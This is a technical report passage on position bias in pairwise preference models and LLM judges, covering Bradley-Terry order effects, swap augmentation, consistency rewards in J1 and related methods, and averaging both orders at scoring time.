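Here πᵢ, the worth of item i, is e raised to the power of its Bradley-Terry score. In log-odds, the order effect is the constant pull introduced earlier, with t = log γ for every pair. Between two equally good items, the first wins with probability γ/(1 + γ), or 60% if γ is 1.5. The maximum-likelihood fit makes the expected number of wins by items in first position equal to the observed number. Statistical packages, including the one that *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025) documents, now offer the effect as a built-in option.

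Liusie and colleagues applied the idea to language models. They wanted to rank many texts using only a small share of the possible comparisons, so running a new pair was often more useful than running the same pair again. Their "product of experts" method treats each comparison as an expert's estimate of the difference between two scores and multiplies the experts' distributions together.

Two randomly chosen texts have an expected score difference of zero, so an unbiased judge should prefer the first one with an average probability of about 0.5. Two general models prompted as judges had averages of 0.51 (Mistral-7B) and 0.78 (Llama2-7B). To correct for position bias, one version of the method subtracts this average from every probability. The Bradley-Terry version shifts the log-odds by the log-odds of the average, which is 1.27 for Llama2-7B. The correction greatly improved the rankings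 from Llama2-7B and hardly affected those from Mistral-7B. For the same number of runs, corrected comparisons in one order ranked texts about as well as averages over both orders, and often better when runs were few.

The shift in the Bradley-Terry version is an acknowledged approximation, and it can be a poor one. Suppose the position lean t is 1.0 on every pair, and the content part s is 3 on half of them and −3 on the other half. The average probability is then 0.55, which has log-odds of 0.20, a fifth of the true lean. Averaging the logits gives exactly 1.0 because the content parts cancel. Both estimates require a random order. If the better text tends to come first, they include some of the model's real preference in the position bias.

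A more serious problem is that t varies between pairs, as the earlier test with identical responses suggested, so subtracting its mean leaves each pair's deviation from that mean. If t is 1 on half the pairs and −1 on the other half, the mean is zero and the correction changes nothing. The correction can also create flips. For example, if a pair has s = 0.3 and t = 0, the model picks a in both orders. If the mean of t over all pairs is 0.5, the corrected logit for the first response is −0.2 when a comes first and −0.8 when b does, so the model picks the second response both times.

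Work on sports has relaxed the assumption of a constant offset in several ways:

- Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, lets the advantage of playing white in chess depend on the average strength of the two players. The evidence for this is thin. In 11,802 decisive games between masters, white's log-odds of winning rose slightly at the highest ratings, a result that Glickman describes as less conclusive than a similar one for draws.
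- Butler and Whelan describe a model that gives each team one strength at home and another away. They point out that a single home advantage often fits the data, perhaps only because there are too few games to detect differences between teams.
- Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, use a general framework in which every pair has a separate probability for each order.

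For response pairs, the first two would need a way to predict the offset from texts the model has never seen. The third makes no assumptions about t, but then nothing learned from one pair helps with another, so the only way to find a pair's offset is to run the model on it in both orders.

### When the better response always comes first

Training data alone can create position bias. Suppose every record lists the winner first, as happens when a program stores pairs as "chosen" and "rejected" and nobody shuffles them. The loss on each record is then −log sigmoid(s + t). A model can reduce this loss without using the texts, by keeping s at zero and adding a constant to its output, which raises t. The loss is 0.69 at t = 0, 0.31 at t = 1 and 0.007 at t = 5, and it approaches zero as t grows.

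This shortcut also stops the model from learning about content. The loss falls at a rate of 1 − sigmoid(s + t) as s increases, and at the same rate as t increases. Once t reaches 5, that rate is below 0.01, so the texts provide almost no training signal. On shuffled test pairs, such a model is right half the time and has an average log loss of 2.5, much worse than the 0.69 from always answering 0.5.

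A milder imbalance has a milder effect of the same kind. Suppose the winner comes first in a share w of the records, whatever the texts are. When a comes first, the odds that a is the winner are then the true odds multiplied by w/(1 − w), so the model that fits the data best has the logit

true log-odds of a beating b + log(w / (1 − w)).

The added constant is the offset of Davidson and Beaver. It equals 1.0, the position part in the running example, if the winner comes first in 73% of the records. The model fits its data correctly, since position did help predict the label there. A developer who knows w can subtract the constant, but if w = 1, the constant is infinite and there may be no learned preference to recover. If the imbalance differs between topics or sources, t will differ too, and subtracting one constant won't remove it.

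### Random order or both orders

Two methods stop position from predicting the label. The first picks the order of the two responses in each record at random, with equal probability. The second, swap augmentation, trains on both orders of each record and swaps the label to match.

For any fixed model, augmentation with both orders and a coin toss between them give the same expected loss, but the variance differs. If the model's losses on a record are L₁ in one order and L₂ in the other, augmentation counts (L₁ + L₂)/2, and a coin toss counts L₁ or L₂ with equal probability. Chen and colleagues prove that averaging a function over a symmetry keeps its mean and removes the part of its variance that comes from the choice of transformation. In the running example with a as the winner, the losses are 0.20 and 0.97, so augmentation always counts 0.59, while a coin toss counts either 0.20 or 0.97.

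Randomizing the order can leave an imbalance by chance. Among 10,000 records, the share with the winner first typically misses 50% by about half a point, which corresponds to an offset of only 0.02. But a large network can also learn patterns within small groups, where chance imbalances are larger. Among 25 records on a rare topic, a typical deviation is 10 points, and a share of 60% corresponds to an offset of 0.41 on that topic. Swap augmentation balances every such group exactly, because both copies of a record belong to the same group. Randomizing the order again on each pass through the data comes close to the same result after many passes, but large models are often trained for only one or two.

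In a linear model, the effect of chance imbalance can be calculated exactly. Suppose each response has 50 features, all independent and normally distributed, and the model predicts a noisy numerical preference from the 100 features of a pair. The table shows the expected error beyond the noise itself, in multiples of the noise variance. The gain from averaging comes from Elesedy and Zaidi's formula, and the other values come from standard least-squares results.

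| Comparisons | One random order | One random order, then averaging | Both orders in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 201 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 1,101 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.048 |

Averaging over both orders after training removes the position part that the model picked up by chance. Training on both orders also improves the content part, because the data then has to determine only 50 weights instead of 100. This extra advantage nearly disappears when data is plentiful.

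Augmentation requires two runs per record to give this benefit. A developer with plenty of labelled records but a limited number of runs can instead use twice as many different records, each run once in a random order. This gives a less noisy estimate of the loss unless the loss varies more between the two orders of a record than between records.

### Why a trained network can stay asymmetric

When a pair appears in both orders with a as the winner, its average loss is

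(−log sigmoid(s + t) − log sigmoid(s − t)) / 2.

Changing the sign of t exchanges the two terms, so the loss is the same for t and −t. It is also convex in t, so for any given s it is lowest at t = 0. In the running example, the position part raises the loss from 0.474 to 0.588. Swap augmentation therefore penalises position bias directly, unlike training with the antisymmetric formula of the previous section. If s and t could be set freely for each pair, minimising the loss would give t = 0 for every pair, even where annotators disagree.

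A network can't choose its outputs for each pair freely, because all pairs share the same weights. Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks*, point out that augmentation minimises a symmetrised loss but doesn't in general produce a symmetric function. They prove that it does produce one for linear models with a convex loss. If such a model favoured the first position, its mirror image would favour the second equally and have the same loss. By convexity, the model halfway between them, which favours neither position, would do at least as well.

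The argument fails for neural networks because their loss isn't convex in the weights. A network and its mirror image can both be good solutions while the network halfway between them is useless, and training ends up near one of them. Training also stops short of the best solution, and Sun and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that a reward network reaches the global minimum. The penalty on t is also weak wherever the model is confident. At s = 5, a position part of 1.0 adds less than 0.004 to the loss. Such pairs won't flip, but the same weights may produce a similar position bias on closer pairs missing from the training data.

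*Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* (2024) proves that if one trains very wide networks from many random starting points on fully augmented data, the average of their outputs obeys the symmetry, even on inputs unlike the training data, although single networks generally don't. *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) extends this to networks of any width, provided the distribution of starting weights is symmetric and the architecture has no built-in bias against the symmetry. Preference models usually fail the first condition because they start from a single pretrained network, and a causal mask may violate the second. Running one model on both orders gives exact symmetry with far less computation than an ensemble.

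Unfamiliar inputs are the greatest risk, since the augmented loss penalises t only on the training pairs. As Chau and colleagues observe, swapped data encourages antisymmetry but doesn't guarantee it on all inputs. Most of the evidence on how far a learned symmetry carries over comes from image networks:

- *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) found that training on shifted images made networks insensitive to shifts mainly for images prepared in the same way as the training images, with no sign of a general rule.
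- *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (2022) is slightly more optimistic. It found that insensitivity to rotation carried over mildly to other kinds of images, but recommends built-in symmetry where the property is critical.

A pair of responses has only two orders, so augmentation can cover both, whereas it can't cover every possible rotation. It still can't cover every possible text. This matters when a preference model supplies the reward for training a language model, because the responses the preference model judges drift away from those it was trained on.

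Averaging also works on a model trained with swapped data, although the gain shrinks as training brings t closer to zero. The formula for the gain in squared error uses no labels, so a developer can measure the gain on a sample of the responses the model will judge and decide whether the second run is worth the extra compute.

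## Training on both orders: what the experiments found

Swap augmentation discourages position bias but can't guarantee its removal, so its effect has to be measured by experiment. Two early ablations each compared a judge trained with swapped copies to one trained without them, but led to different conclusions. Meta's J1 project later tested augmentation alongside a stronger remedy, a reward given only when the judge is right in both orders.

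### An early disagreement

Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) introduced the name "swap augmentation" in *JudgeLM*. They fine-tuned Vicuna, an early open chat model, to score two answers, using scores and explanations from GPT-4 as training data. To make a swapped copy of an example, they exchanged the answers, the scores and the answer numbers in GPT-4's explanation. The usual remedy at the time was to judge every pair in both orders and call a tie if the verdicts differed. Zhu and colleagues considered this a compromise because it doubles the computation and leaves the judge as biased as before.

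Their ablation used a 7-billion-parameter model, 3,500 training examples and a validation set of 5,000 pairs. All figures are percentages.

| | Without swapping | With swapping |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict in both orders | 73.5 | 78.9 |
| Changed verdict, favouring the first place | 19.8 | 15.3 |
| Changed verdict, favouring the second place | 6.7 | 5.8 |
| Agreement with GPT-4 | 75.9 | 76.5 |

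With 5,000 pairs, a 5.4-point rise in consistency is too large to be due to chance in which pairs were in the validation set. Most of the rise came from a weaker bias towards the first position. The training labels probably didn't cause that bias, since GPT-4, which produced them, had a slight bias towards the second position.

A year later, Park, Jwa and colleagues got a different result in *OffsetBias* (2024). They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 80,000 preference pairs in both orders, along with 197,000 examples that ask for a rating of a single response. They then trained again without the swapped copies. Their three benchmarks were MT-Bench, HHH-Alignment (which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness) and LLMBar (which tests whether a judge notices that a polished answer ignores the instruction).

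| Benchmark | Pairs | Accuracy, without → with swapping | Same verdict in both orders, without → with swapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 419 | 76.4 → 81.4 | 88.5 → 91.9 |
| HHH-Alignment | 221 | 88.5 → 88.7 | 93.2 → 90.0 |
| MT-Bench | 2,354 | 78.7 → 80.5 | 88.3 → 88.4 |

Accuracy rose on all three benchmarks, but agreement between the two orders rose only on LLMBar, by 14 pairs. It fell by 7 pairs on HHH-Alignment and did not change on the largest benchmark. Both changes are small enough that they could be due to chance. Park and colleagues concluded that swapping makes the judge more accurate without significantly improving its consistency between orders.

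The amount of data may explain much of the disagreement. In the linear model of the previous section, training on both orders helped most when data was scarce, and the JudgeLM ablation used 3,500 examples while OffsetBias used 80,000 pairs. JudgeLM's final models, which combine swap augmentation with two techniques for handling reference answers, partly support this explanation. At 7 billion parameters, the combination reached 83.6% consistency, against 82.6% for a plain model trained on 100,000 examples. But at 33 billion parameters the figures were 91.4% and 87.9%, so more data does not always remove the benefit.

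The two test sets also differ, since JudgeLM drew its validation pairs from the same collection of questions and models as its training pairs, while OffsetBias used outside benchmarks. The image studies found that a symmetry learned from examples tends to weaken on unfamiliar inputs, so JudgeLM's test was easier. The base models and label sources differed too, and nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

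In both ablations, swapping adds training examples as well as changing the order. The added examples alone could explain the accuracy gains in OffsetBias, but they are a weaker explanation of JudgeLM's gain in consistency. The 7B JudgeLM reached 78.3% consistency with 3,500 swapped examples and nearly the same with 10,000 different examples and no swapping. Its agreement with GPT-4, however, rose by 0.6 points with swapping and by 3.0 points with the larger dataset. Swapping mainly improved consistency, while more data also improved agreement, which suggests that changing the order did have an effect of its own.

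A lopsided dataset can't explain the OffsetBias result either. The judge scored at least 76% over both orders. If the better response had always come first in the unswapped data, the judge would have learned to pick the first response and scored about 50%.

### Three ways to train one judge

Whitehouse and colleagues ran the cleanest comparison. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a judge on 22,000 artificial preference pairs in which the better response is known in advance. For 17,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, the worse response answers a deliberately altered version of the prompt, and for 5,000 mathematics problems, the worse response reaches a wrong answer. They instructed the judge in its prompt not to let the order of the responses influence its decision.

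The training method was group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. For each input, the judge writes several judgments (five in this case), and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The three versions of the judge differ in how the two orders enter:

- **Single order:** each pair appears in one order, chosen at random, and a correct verdict earns 1.
- **Both orders:** each pair appears in both orders within the same batch, and each correct verdict earns 1.
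- **Consistency reward:** each pair again appears in both orders, but the judge earns 1 only if it is right in both.

The table shows how often each judge changed its verdict and how often it was right in both orders. PPE Correctness has 12,700 pairs of responses to problems with checkable answers, and JudgeBench has 350 difficult pairs. For the pointwise judges, which can't flip, the flip columns show ties.

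| Judge | PPE Correctness: flips or ties | PPE Correctness: right in both | JudgeBench: flips or ties | JudgeBench: right in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, before training | 44.1 | 30.2 | 37.4 | 32.3 |
| 8B, single order | 36.7 | 38.3 | 32.9 | 36.6 |
| 8B, both orders | 36.8 | 39.1 | 27.7 | 42.0 |
| 8B, consistency reward | 28.7 | 43.9 | 26.0 | 45.4 |
| 70B, both orders | 21.9 | 61.2 | 20.6 | 60.0 |
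| 8B, pointwise | 9.4 | 53.8 | 8.0 | 57.7 |
| 70B, pointwise | 13.7 | 65.0 | 16.6 | 60.0 |

On PPE Correctness, training the judge on both orders did not change the flip rate. OffsetBias also found that swapping had no effect on consistency on its largest benchmark. The consistency reward cut the flip rate on PPE Correctness by 8 points, slightly more than the whole effect of training in a single order.

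On JudgeBench, by contrast, most of the improvement came from the second order and little from the reward. But the three flip rates correspond to 115, 97 and 91 pairs, and differences of 18 and 6 pairs could be due to chance.

Another pair of runs in the same paper shows how noisy JudgeBench is. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation, so if every verdict is either right or wrong, giving wrong verdicts a negative reward instead of zero should change nothing. When Whitehouse and colleagues made this change, the share of JudgeBench pairs judged correctly in both orders went from 42.0% to 44.9%, and on FollowBenchEval, a set of 205 pairs, it went from 48.3% to 42.0%. Accuracy on PPE Correctness changed by 0.1 points. The consistency reward's gain of 3.4 points on JudgeBench is therefore hardly larger than the 2.9-point difference between these two nearly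 equivalent runs, and the PPE Correctness result should carry much more weight.

The gain there came mostly from verdicts changing less often when the order was swapped. The consistency-trained judge had slightly lower accuracy averaged over the two orders than the both-order judge (58.3% versus 58.8%), but the share of pairs it judged correctly in both orders was 4.8 points higher. By the identity given earlier, the lower flip rate adds 4.05 points and the lower average accuracy subtracts 0.5. The remaining 1.25 points probably reflect fewer unreadable verdicts.

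None of the three methods removed the lean towards one position. On JudgeBench, the single-order judge was right on 48.3% of pairs in the benchmark's order and 59.4% in reverse. The consistency-trained judge had a similar gap in the same direction (52.3% and 64.6%), but the both-order judge leaned the other way (63.1% and 51.4%). These gaps of 11 to 12 points are about half the 25-point gap of the untrained model. A training objective that treats both orders alike doesn't favour a lean in either direction, so which way a judge leans may depend on chance differences in training.

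EvalPlanner, an earlier 8B judge trained on the same pairs by another method, changed its verdict with the order of the responses on 25.7% of PPE Correctness pairs, a lower rate than any joint J1 judge of its size. But it was also right in both orders less often than any of those judges, on 37.3% of pairs.

### Why the reward works where the second order did not

Let q₁ be the probability that a sampled verdict is right when the better response comes first, and q₂ the probability when it comes second. With an ordinary reward for each correct verdict, the expected reward on a pair is (q₁ + q₂)/2, whether the judge sees both orders or one at random. The first two J1 set-ups therefore have the same objective, so their nearly identical flip rates on PPE Correctness are expected.

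The consistency reward pays q₁q₂, if the judge samples its verdicts independently. Write m for the average of q₁ and q₂, and d for half their difference. Then

q₁q₂ = m² − d².

The judge's reward rises with its accuracy and falls if its verdicts depend on the order. A judge that is right 90% of the time in one order and 50% in the other gets a reward of 0.45, while one that is right 70% of the time in both gets 0.49. With the ordinary reward, both get 0.70.

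The ordinary reward can even encourage position bias. Suppose the judge leans towards the wrong response, with a logit of −1 for the right one in both orders. It then picks the right response 27% of the time. Adding a position part of 3 changes the logits to 2 and −4, so the judge is right 88% of the time in one order and 2% in the other, an average of 45%. Training on correct verdicts pushes the judge towards this bias, because a judge that always names the same position is right in one of the two orders. The consistency reward discourages the bias, because the chance of being right in both orders, q₁q₂, falls from 0.07 to 0.02.

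This differs from supervised training. The log loss of the previous section penalises a position part on every pair that appears in both orders, including pairs that the model gets wrong. A judge that is right only 58% of the time, as on PPE Correctness, must lean the wrong way on many pairs, and on those pairs an ordinary reward works against consistency. That may be why adding the second order helped JudgeLM, which learned by imitating GPT-4's scores, but had no measurable effect on J1 on its larger benchmark. It doesn't explain OffsetBias, whose judge also learned from labelled examples.

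In *R3-SQL*, Han, Jeong and colleagues (2026) adapted the consistency reward to a model that chooses between two database queries. The model earns 1 for a correct verdict and a further 0.5 if it is also correct when the queries are swapped. They did not tune the size of the bonus. The table compares the average reward per judgment for four hypothetical judges.

| Judge | Reward for each correct verdict | J1's consistency reward | R3-SQL |
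|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Always picks the first place | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| Always wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

R3-SQL's version penalizes a judge less for always picking the same position, but it still lets a weak judge learn something. If every judgment in a group earns zero, GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from for that pair. This will happen more often when a judge is rewarded only for being correct in both orders.

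Han and colleagues report that their consistency objective improved robustness to input order by 11.89 percentage points. The objective includes both the swapped examples and the bonus, so the figure may combine their effects. Database queries are also an unusually favourable case, because the model's input includes each query's results and one query in each training pair is demonstrably wrong.

### A larger judge, and one that scores responses separately

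The 70B judge changed its verdict on 21.9% of PPE Correctness examples when the answer order was swapped, 15 percentage points less than the 8B judge trained on both orders. This gap is nearly twice the effect of the consistency reward. The larger judge also started from a newer Llama model and trained with no penalty for moving away from it, so size may not explain the whole gap. Whitehouse and colleagues don't report a 70B judge trained with the consistency reward, so we don't know whether the two gains would add up.

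Whitehouse and colleagues trained the pointwise judge without human-assigned scores. The judge scored each response in a pair separately and was rewarded if the better response got the higher score.

The pointwise judge's large lead in the "right in both" columns comes mostly from that measure counting both ties and flips as failures. On PPE Correctness, the 8B pointwise judge ties far less often than the best 8B joint judge flips. If each tie counts as half a success, as a flipped pair does in average accuracy, the pointwise judge scores 53.8 + 4.7 = 58.5%, compared with the joint judge's average accuracy of 58.3%. The two are therefore about equally good at telling responses apart on this benchmark, and the joint judge's dependence on order cancels the advantage of its greater expressiveness. At 70B, the same calculation gives 71.9% for the pointwise judge and 72.6% for the joint judge.

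Ties are easier to fix than flips. When Whitehouse and colleagues averaged 32 sampled scores for each response, the pointwise judge's accuracy on PPE Correctness rose from 53.8% to 60.7% with the 8B model and from 65.0% to 74.8% with the 70B model. On human preferences from Chatbot Arena, the 70B model's accuracy rose from 50.6% to 65.1%, close to the 66.3% that the joint judge reached in a single run.

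Despite the consistency reward's results, the 8B judge in the paper's main comparisons was trained on both orders without it. Whitehouse and colleagues selected their models by accuracy on RewardBench, which they ran in a single order. Accuracy in a single order doesn't measure consistency, so it gives a developer no reason to prefer the more consistent judge.

### A penalty on the probabilities

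If a joint model outputs a probability, training can act on the disagreement itself. Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, did this in Pairwise-RL, a method developed at ByteDance. Their reward model answers yes or no to the question of whether one response is better than the other. They trained it on 261,760 human comparisons, with both orders of each pair in the same batch, because they found that starting from a pretrained language model often brings a strong position bias with it. In this report's notation, the loss on a pair is

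cross-entropy + 0.1 × (p(a,b) + p(b,a) − 1)².

Cross-entropy here is the log loss from the previous section. The bracketed term is zero when the model satisfies order symmetry. In the running example, with probabilities of 0.82 and 0.62, the term is 0.44 and the weighted penalty is 0.019.

That is small compared with the 0.114 that cross-entropy over both orders already adds for the same bias, by the earlier calculation. The proportion is similar for other pairs. For a small position part t, with p = sigmoid(s), cross-entropy adds about p(1 − p)t²/2 and the penalty adds about 0.4 × (p(1 − p)t)². The ratio of the penalty to the cross-entropy term is therefore about 0.8 × p(1 − p), which is never more than a fifth. For a large t, the penalty levels off at 0.1 while cross-entropy keeps rising.

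Xu, Zuo and their co-workers kept the weight small to preserve some difference between the two positions, but they don't explain why. One possible reason is that they average the two orders when they use the model as a reward. They liken this to averaging several models, which helps only if the models make different errors. A heavy penalty also risks producing a model that answers 0.5 to everything, since such a model incurs no penalty. J1's reward avoids this because it gives no credit for agreement on the wrong response.

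The paper includes no version of the model trained without the penalty and gives no flip rates, so it can't show what effect the penalty had. The calculation suggests that swapping the examples accounted for most of the reduction in position bias.

### A correction for each batch

The first training stage of the judge in *Writing-Zero* shows that perfectly balanced examples can still produce a biased model. Researchers at Alibaba had Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge 1,000 pairs of creative writing in both orders. Claude gave the higher score to the first text about 60% of the time. The researchers kept the 500 pairs that Claude judged correctly in both orders and fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on the resulting 1,000 correct judgments. The fine-tuned model still clearly favoured the second text, whereas Claude had favoured the first.

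Reinforcement learning evened out the average share of verdicts for each position, but the share still varied between batches. To reduce that variation, the researchers changed the training weight of correct verdicts. When the better text came first, they multiplied the weight by the number of verdicts for the second position in that batch, divided by half the batch size. When the better text came second, they used the number of verdicts for the first position instead. In a batch with 60 verdicts for the first position and 40 for the second, the weight is multiplied by 0.8 for a correct choice of the first text and by 1.2 for a correct choice of the second. Incorrect verdicts kept their usual weight.

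The spread between batches visibly narrowed with this weighting. The comparison isolates the effect of the weighting well enough, but its outcome measure gives little information about individual pairs. The weights depend only on the batch total, in which opposite leans on different pairs cancel out. The paper plots the two shares but reports no flip rates.

Variation between batches isn't always a sign of bias. A perfectly consistent judge is guaranteed to split its verdicts evenly between the two positions only if the batch holds both orders of every pair. The training procedure discarded inputs on which the judge's sampled verdicts were all right or all wrong, and by the late stages it was discarding more than 95% of inputs. This filtering could easily keep one order of a pair and discard the other. It also leaves mostly pairs on which the judge is unsure, where position bias has the most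 influence.

### Consistency as a by-product

Some of the largest gains in consistency came from changes that have nothing to do with order. The plain JudgeLM models, trained without swapped copies, gave the same verdict in both orders on the following percentages of pairs:

| Model size | 3,500 examples | 10,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 73.5 | 78.3 | 80.9 | 82.6 |
| 13B | 78.9 | 81.9 | 83.0 | 83.0 |
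| 33B | 85.2 | 86.4 | 87.3 | 87.9 |

The developers of FARE (2025), a family of judging models, likewise found that consistency rises with the amount of training data. In JudgeLM, size mattered even more: the 33B model with 3,500 examples was more consistent than the 7B model with 100,000. Giving the 7B judge a reference answer for each question, in training and testing, raised its consistency from 73.5% to 81.2%, which is more than swap augmentation achieved. (GPT-4 also saw the reference answers when it produced the labels for this version, so the labels changed as well.)

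OffsetBias contains a similar result. Park and colleagues made 8,504 new pairs, mainly to teach judges to reject answers that look good but contain a serious error. Adding these pairs to the training data raised agreement between the orders from 82.6% to 91.9% on LLMBar, from 83.7% to 90.0% on HHH-Alignment, and from 78.6% to 88.4% on MT-Bench. Both versions of the judge had trained on swapped copies, so the gains came from the new pairs, probably because they increased the content part s rather than reducing the position bias.

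*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge to be consistent with its own verdicts, using a reward that doesn't compare the two orders. The judge writes eight judgments for each pair, and the training label depends on the average of their verdicts and the average of the labels from earlier rounds. A judgment's reward is 1 if it matches the label and −1 if it doesn't, with a bonus of 0.1 for matching judgments whose written critiques most resemble the others.

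The resulting judge was still less sensitive to order. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B, where "ordinary reinforcement learning" means training on human labels. The last column is estimated as twice the difference between the two RewardBench columns, assuming that accuracy in the single order is close to the average over both orders.

| Version | RewardBench, one order | RewardBench, right in both | JudgeBench, right in both | Estimated flip rate on RewardBench |
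|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 78.6 | 69.7 | 50.0 | 18 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 80.0 | 71.4 | 51.1 | 17 |
| ConsistRM | 80.3 | 74.2 | 56.1 | 12 |

Ordinary accuracy hardly differs between the two trained versions, so the improvement in the RewardBench column for both orders must come mainly from fewer flips. Liang and colleagues suggest that a judge learns shallow associations from human labels on difficult pairs, and that its own stable verdicts are better training targets. The experiment can't test this, because ConsistRM both replaces the labels and adds the bonus for similar critiques. The effect also varies with the model. For Qwen3-8B, the gain over ordinary reinforcement learning on JudgeBench was 1.5 points in one of the paper's tables and 0.5 in another. Rubric-ARM's stability in the earlier swap tests is equally hard to attribute to a single cause.

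Self-training can reinforce a judge's position bias, a risk that J1's reward does not carry. If the judge consistently picks the first response in some pair because of its position, the majority vote over its own judgments makes that choice the label, and the judge is then trained on it. This can't have happened on most pairs in ConsistRM, because the share of correct labels rose from 80% to 92% during training. Presenting each pair in both orders before taking the vote would guard against this problem.

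More training data and larger models reduce a judge's overall preference for one position faster than they reduce how often its verdict changes when the answers are swapped. As the plain JudgeLM grew from 7B parameters with 3,500 training examples to 33B with 100,000, the share of pairs on which it changed its verdict in favour of the first position fell from 19.8% to 6.9%. The share in favour of the second position fell only from 6.7% to 5.2%. The largest model had almost no overall preference for either position, but it still changed its verdict on 12% of the pairs.

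## Averaging both orders at scoring time: gains, costs and use as a reward

Training on both orders leaves some position bias, so many developers also run the finished model on both orders and combine the outputs. The accuracy gain depends on the model and the method of combining.

### What averaging adds to a trained model

ByteDance's Pairwise-RL contains the most direct test on a trained preference model. Xu and colleagues measured their reward model's accuracy with the response placed first, with it placed second, and with the two probabilities averaged. All figures are percentages, and the last column is calculated from the others.

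| Test set | Response first | Response second | Averaged | Gain over the mean of the two orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data like the training data | 68.3 | 68.4 | 69.5 | 1.15 |
| Unfamiliar prompts | 74.4 | 70.5 | 74.4 | 1.95 |
| RewardBench | 89.5 | 90.2 | 91.0 | 1.15 |

According to the paper's text, averaging is consistently better than either order, but on the unfamiliar prompts it only matched the better one. Matching the better order is still useful, because a developer can't know in advance which order will do better on new data. In this paper, the first place did better on one set and the second place did slightly better on another.

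By the formula given earlier, the gain equals the flip rate times (c − 1/2), where c is the share of flipped pairs on which the average picks the right winner. The paper doesn't report the flip rate, but c would be about 60% if 20% of the unfamiliar pairs flipped, and about 70% if 10% did. The model had also trained on both orders with a consistency penalty, so it probably had less bias to remove than most models.

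Averaging can also determine whether the joint model outperforms a pointwise model. In the same test, the pointwise model scored 70.9% on the unfamiliar prompts. The joint model scored 3.5 points higher with averaging, but 0.4 points lower using only its worse order.

A second measurement comes from *pairjudge* (Li, 2024), a software library based on an entry to a Kaggle competition. Teams predicted whether people in Chatbot Arena had preferred one of two answers or called a tie, and the entry placed fourth among 1,849 teams. It used a 9-billion-parameter model and averaged over both orders, but the library's documentation doesn't report the effect of averaging for that model. It does for a 0.5-billion-parameter judge, whose verdict changed on 29.2% of 2,000 held-out pairs when the answers were swapped. Averaging lowered this judge's log loss from 1.0496 to 1.0462 and its accuracy from 45.6%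 to 45.1%.

Assigning each of the three outcomes a probability of one third gives a log loss of 1.0986. The judge's log loss was only 0.049 lower, and averaging increased that advantage by about 7%. The drop in accuracy amounts to 10 pairs and could be chance. Averaging has little to recover here because a judge this weak has little preference based on content.

Averaging also doesn't correct the tie probability when a judge can call ties. Two identical answers get equal chances of winning, but the probability of a tie can still be far too low. The competition code therefore overrode the model on identical answers and set the tie probability to 88%.

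### Ties or probabilities

Many judges return only a verdict. In *Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting*, Qin, Jagerman and colleagues (2023) used general models to rank search results and queried each pair of passages in both orders. A passage that won in both orders got one point, and if the verdicts conflicted, each passage got half a point. They mentioned that probabilities could replace these fixed points.

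In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) measured how the tie rule affects accuracy, using five general models prompted as judges. Of the human labels on 400 pairs from MT-Bench, 24% were ties, while all 200 pairs from LLMBar have a clear winner. The table shows percentage agreement with the labels for a single order and for the tie rule.

| Judge | MT-Bench, one order → tie rule | LLMBar, one order → tie rule |
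|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 → 68.2 | 80.0 → 78.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 → 68.0 | 66.5 → 60.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 → 66.5 | 73.4 → 62.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 → 58.8 | 74.0 → 70.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 → 66.7 | 83.5 → 76.0 |

The tie rule helped every judge on MT-Bench and hurt every judge on LLMBar. The paper's text gives the losses as 3 to 13 points, but its table shows 1.5 to 11.1. Llama's 13-point loss came from a different strategy, which combined the tie rule with a longer prompt.

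The scoring explains much of this pattern. A tie counted as correct only if the human label was also a tie. LLMBar has no tied human labels, so every tie was an error, and a judge got credit only for pairs it judged correctly in both orders. By the identity given earlier, this lowers accuracy by half the flip rate. GPT-4o's drop of 11.1 points therefore suggests a flip rate of about 22%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's drop of 1.5 points suggests about 3%, if the single order was typical and the judges seldom called ties themselves.

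The tie rule loses these points because it ignores how strongly the model preferred one response in each order, as in the running example. When a pair has a definite winner, a tie is always wrong, but the average is right whenever the content part has the right sign. For GPT-4o on LLMBar, averaging would have beaten a single order if it had picked the right winner on just over half of the flipped pairs.

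On MT-Bench, the same tie rule helped because people often call ties on close pairs, where the model's verdict is also most likely to flip when the order is swapped. Gemini 2.5 Flash called only 17 ties when it judged pairs in a single order, compared with 97 in the human labels. The rule raised its count to 51, correcting 31 verdicts and making 12 correct ones wrong.

Soumik calls position bias negligible in these models because they showed almost no preference for either position when the two responses were identical. But GPT-4o's ties rose from 14 to 83 under the tie rule, so dozens of its verdicts on non-identical responses must have changed. Two of the general judges described earlier showed the same pattern.

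Zeng, Tendolkar and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-RankFusion*, compared ties with probabilities, with both methods using the same two calls per pair. They had nine general models sort 100 search results for each of 43 queries, and scored the rankings by NDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when relevant results appear near the top. Using probabilities instead of ties raised the score by 1.7 to 4.3 points for eight models and lowered it by 0.1 for the ninth.

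Ties are especially harmful in sorting. The algorithm moves a passage up only if it beats the one above, so a tie can leave a relevant passage behind a worse one. Ties also create contradictions, such as when a ties with b and b ties with c, but c beats a. With GPT-4, Zeng and colleagues found about 4,500 contradictory triples per query. Fewer than 2% were cycles in which each passage beat the next, and the rest all contained a tie.

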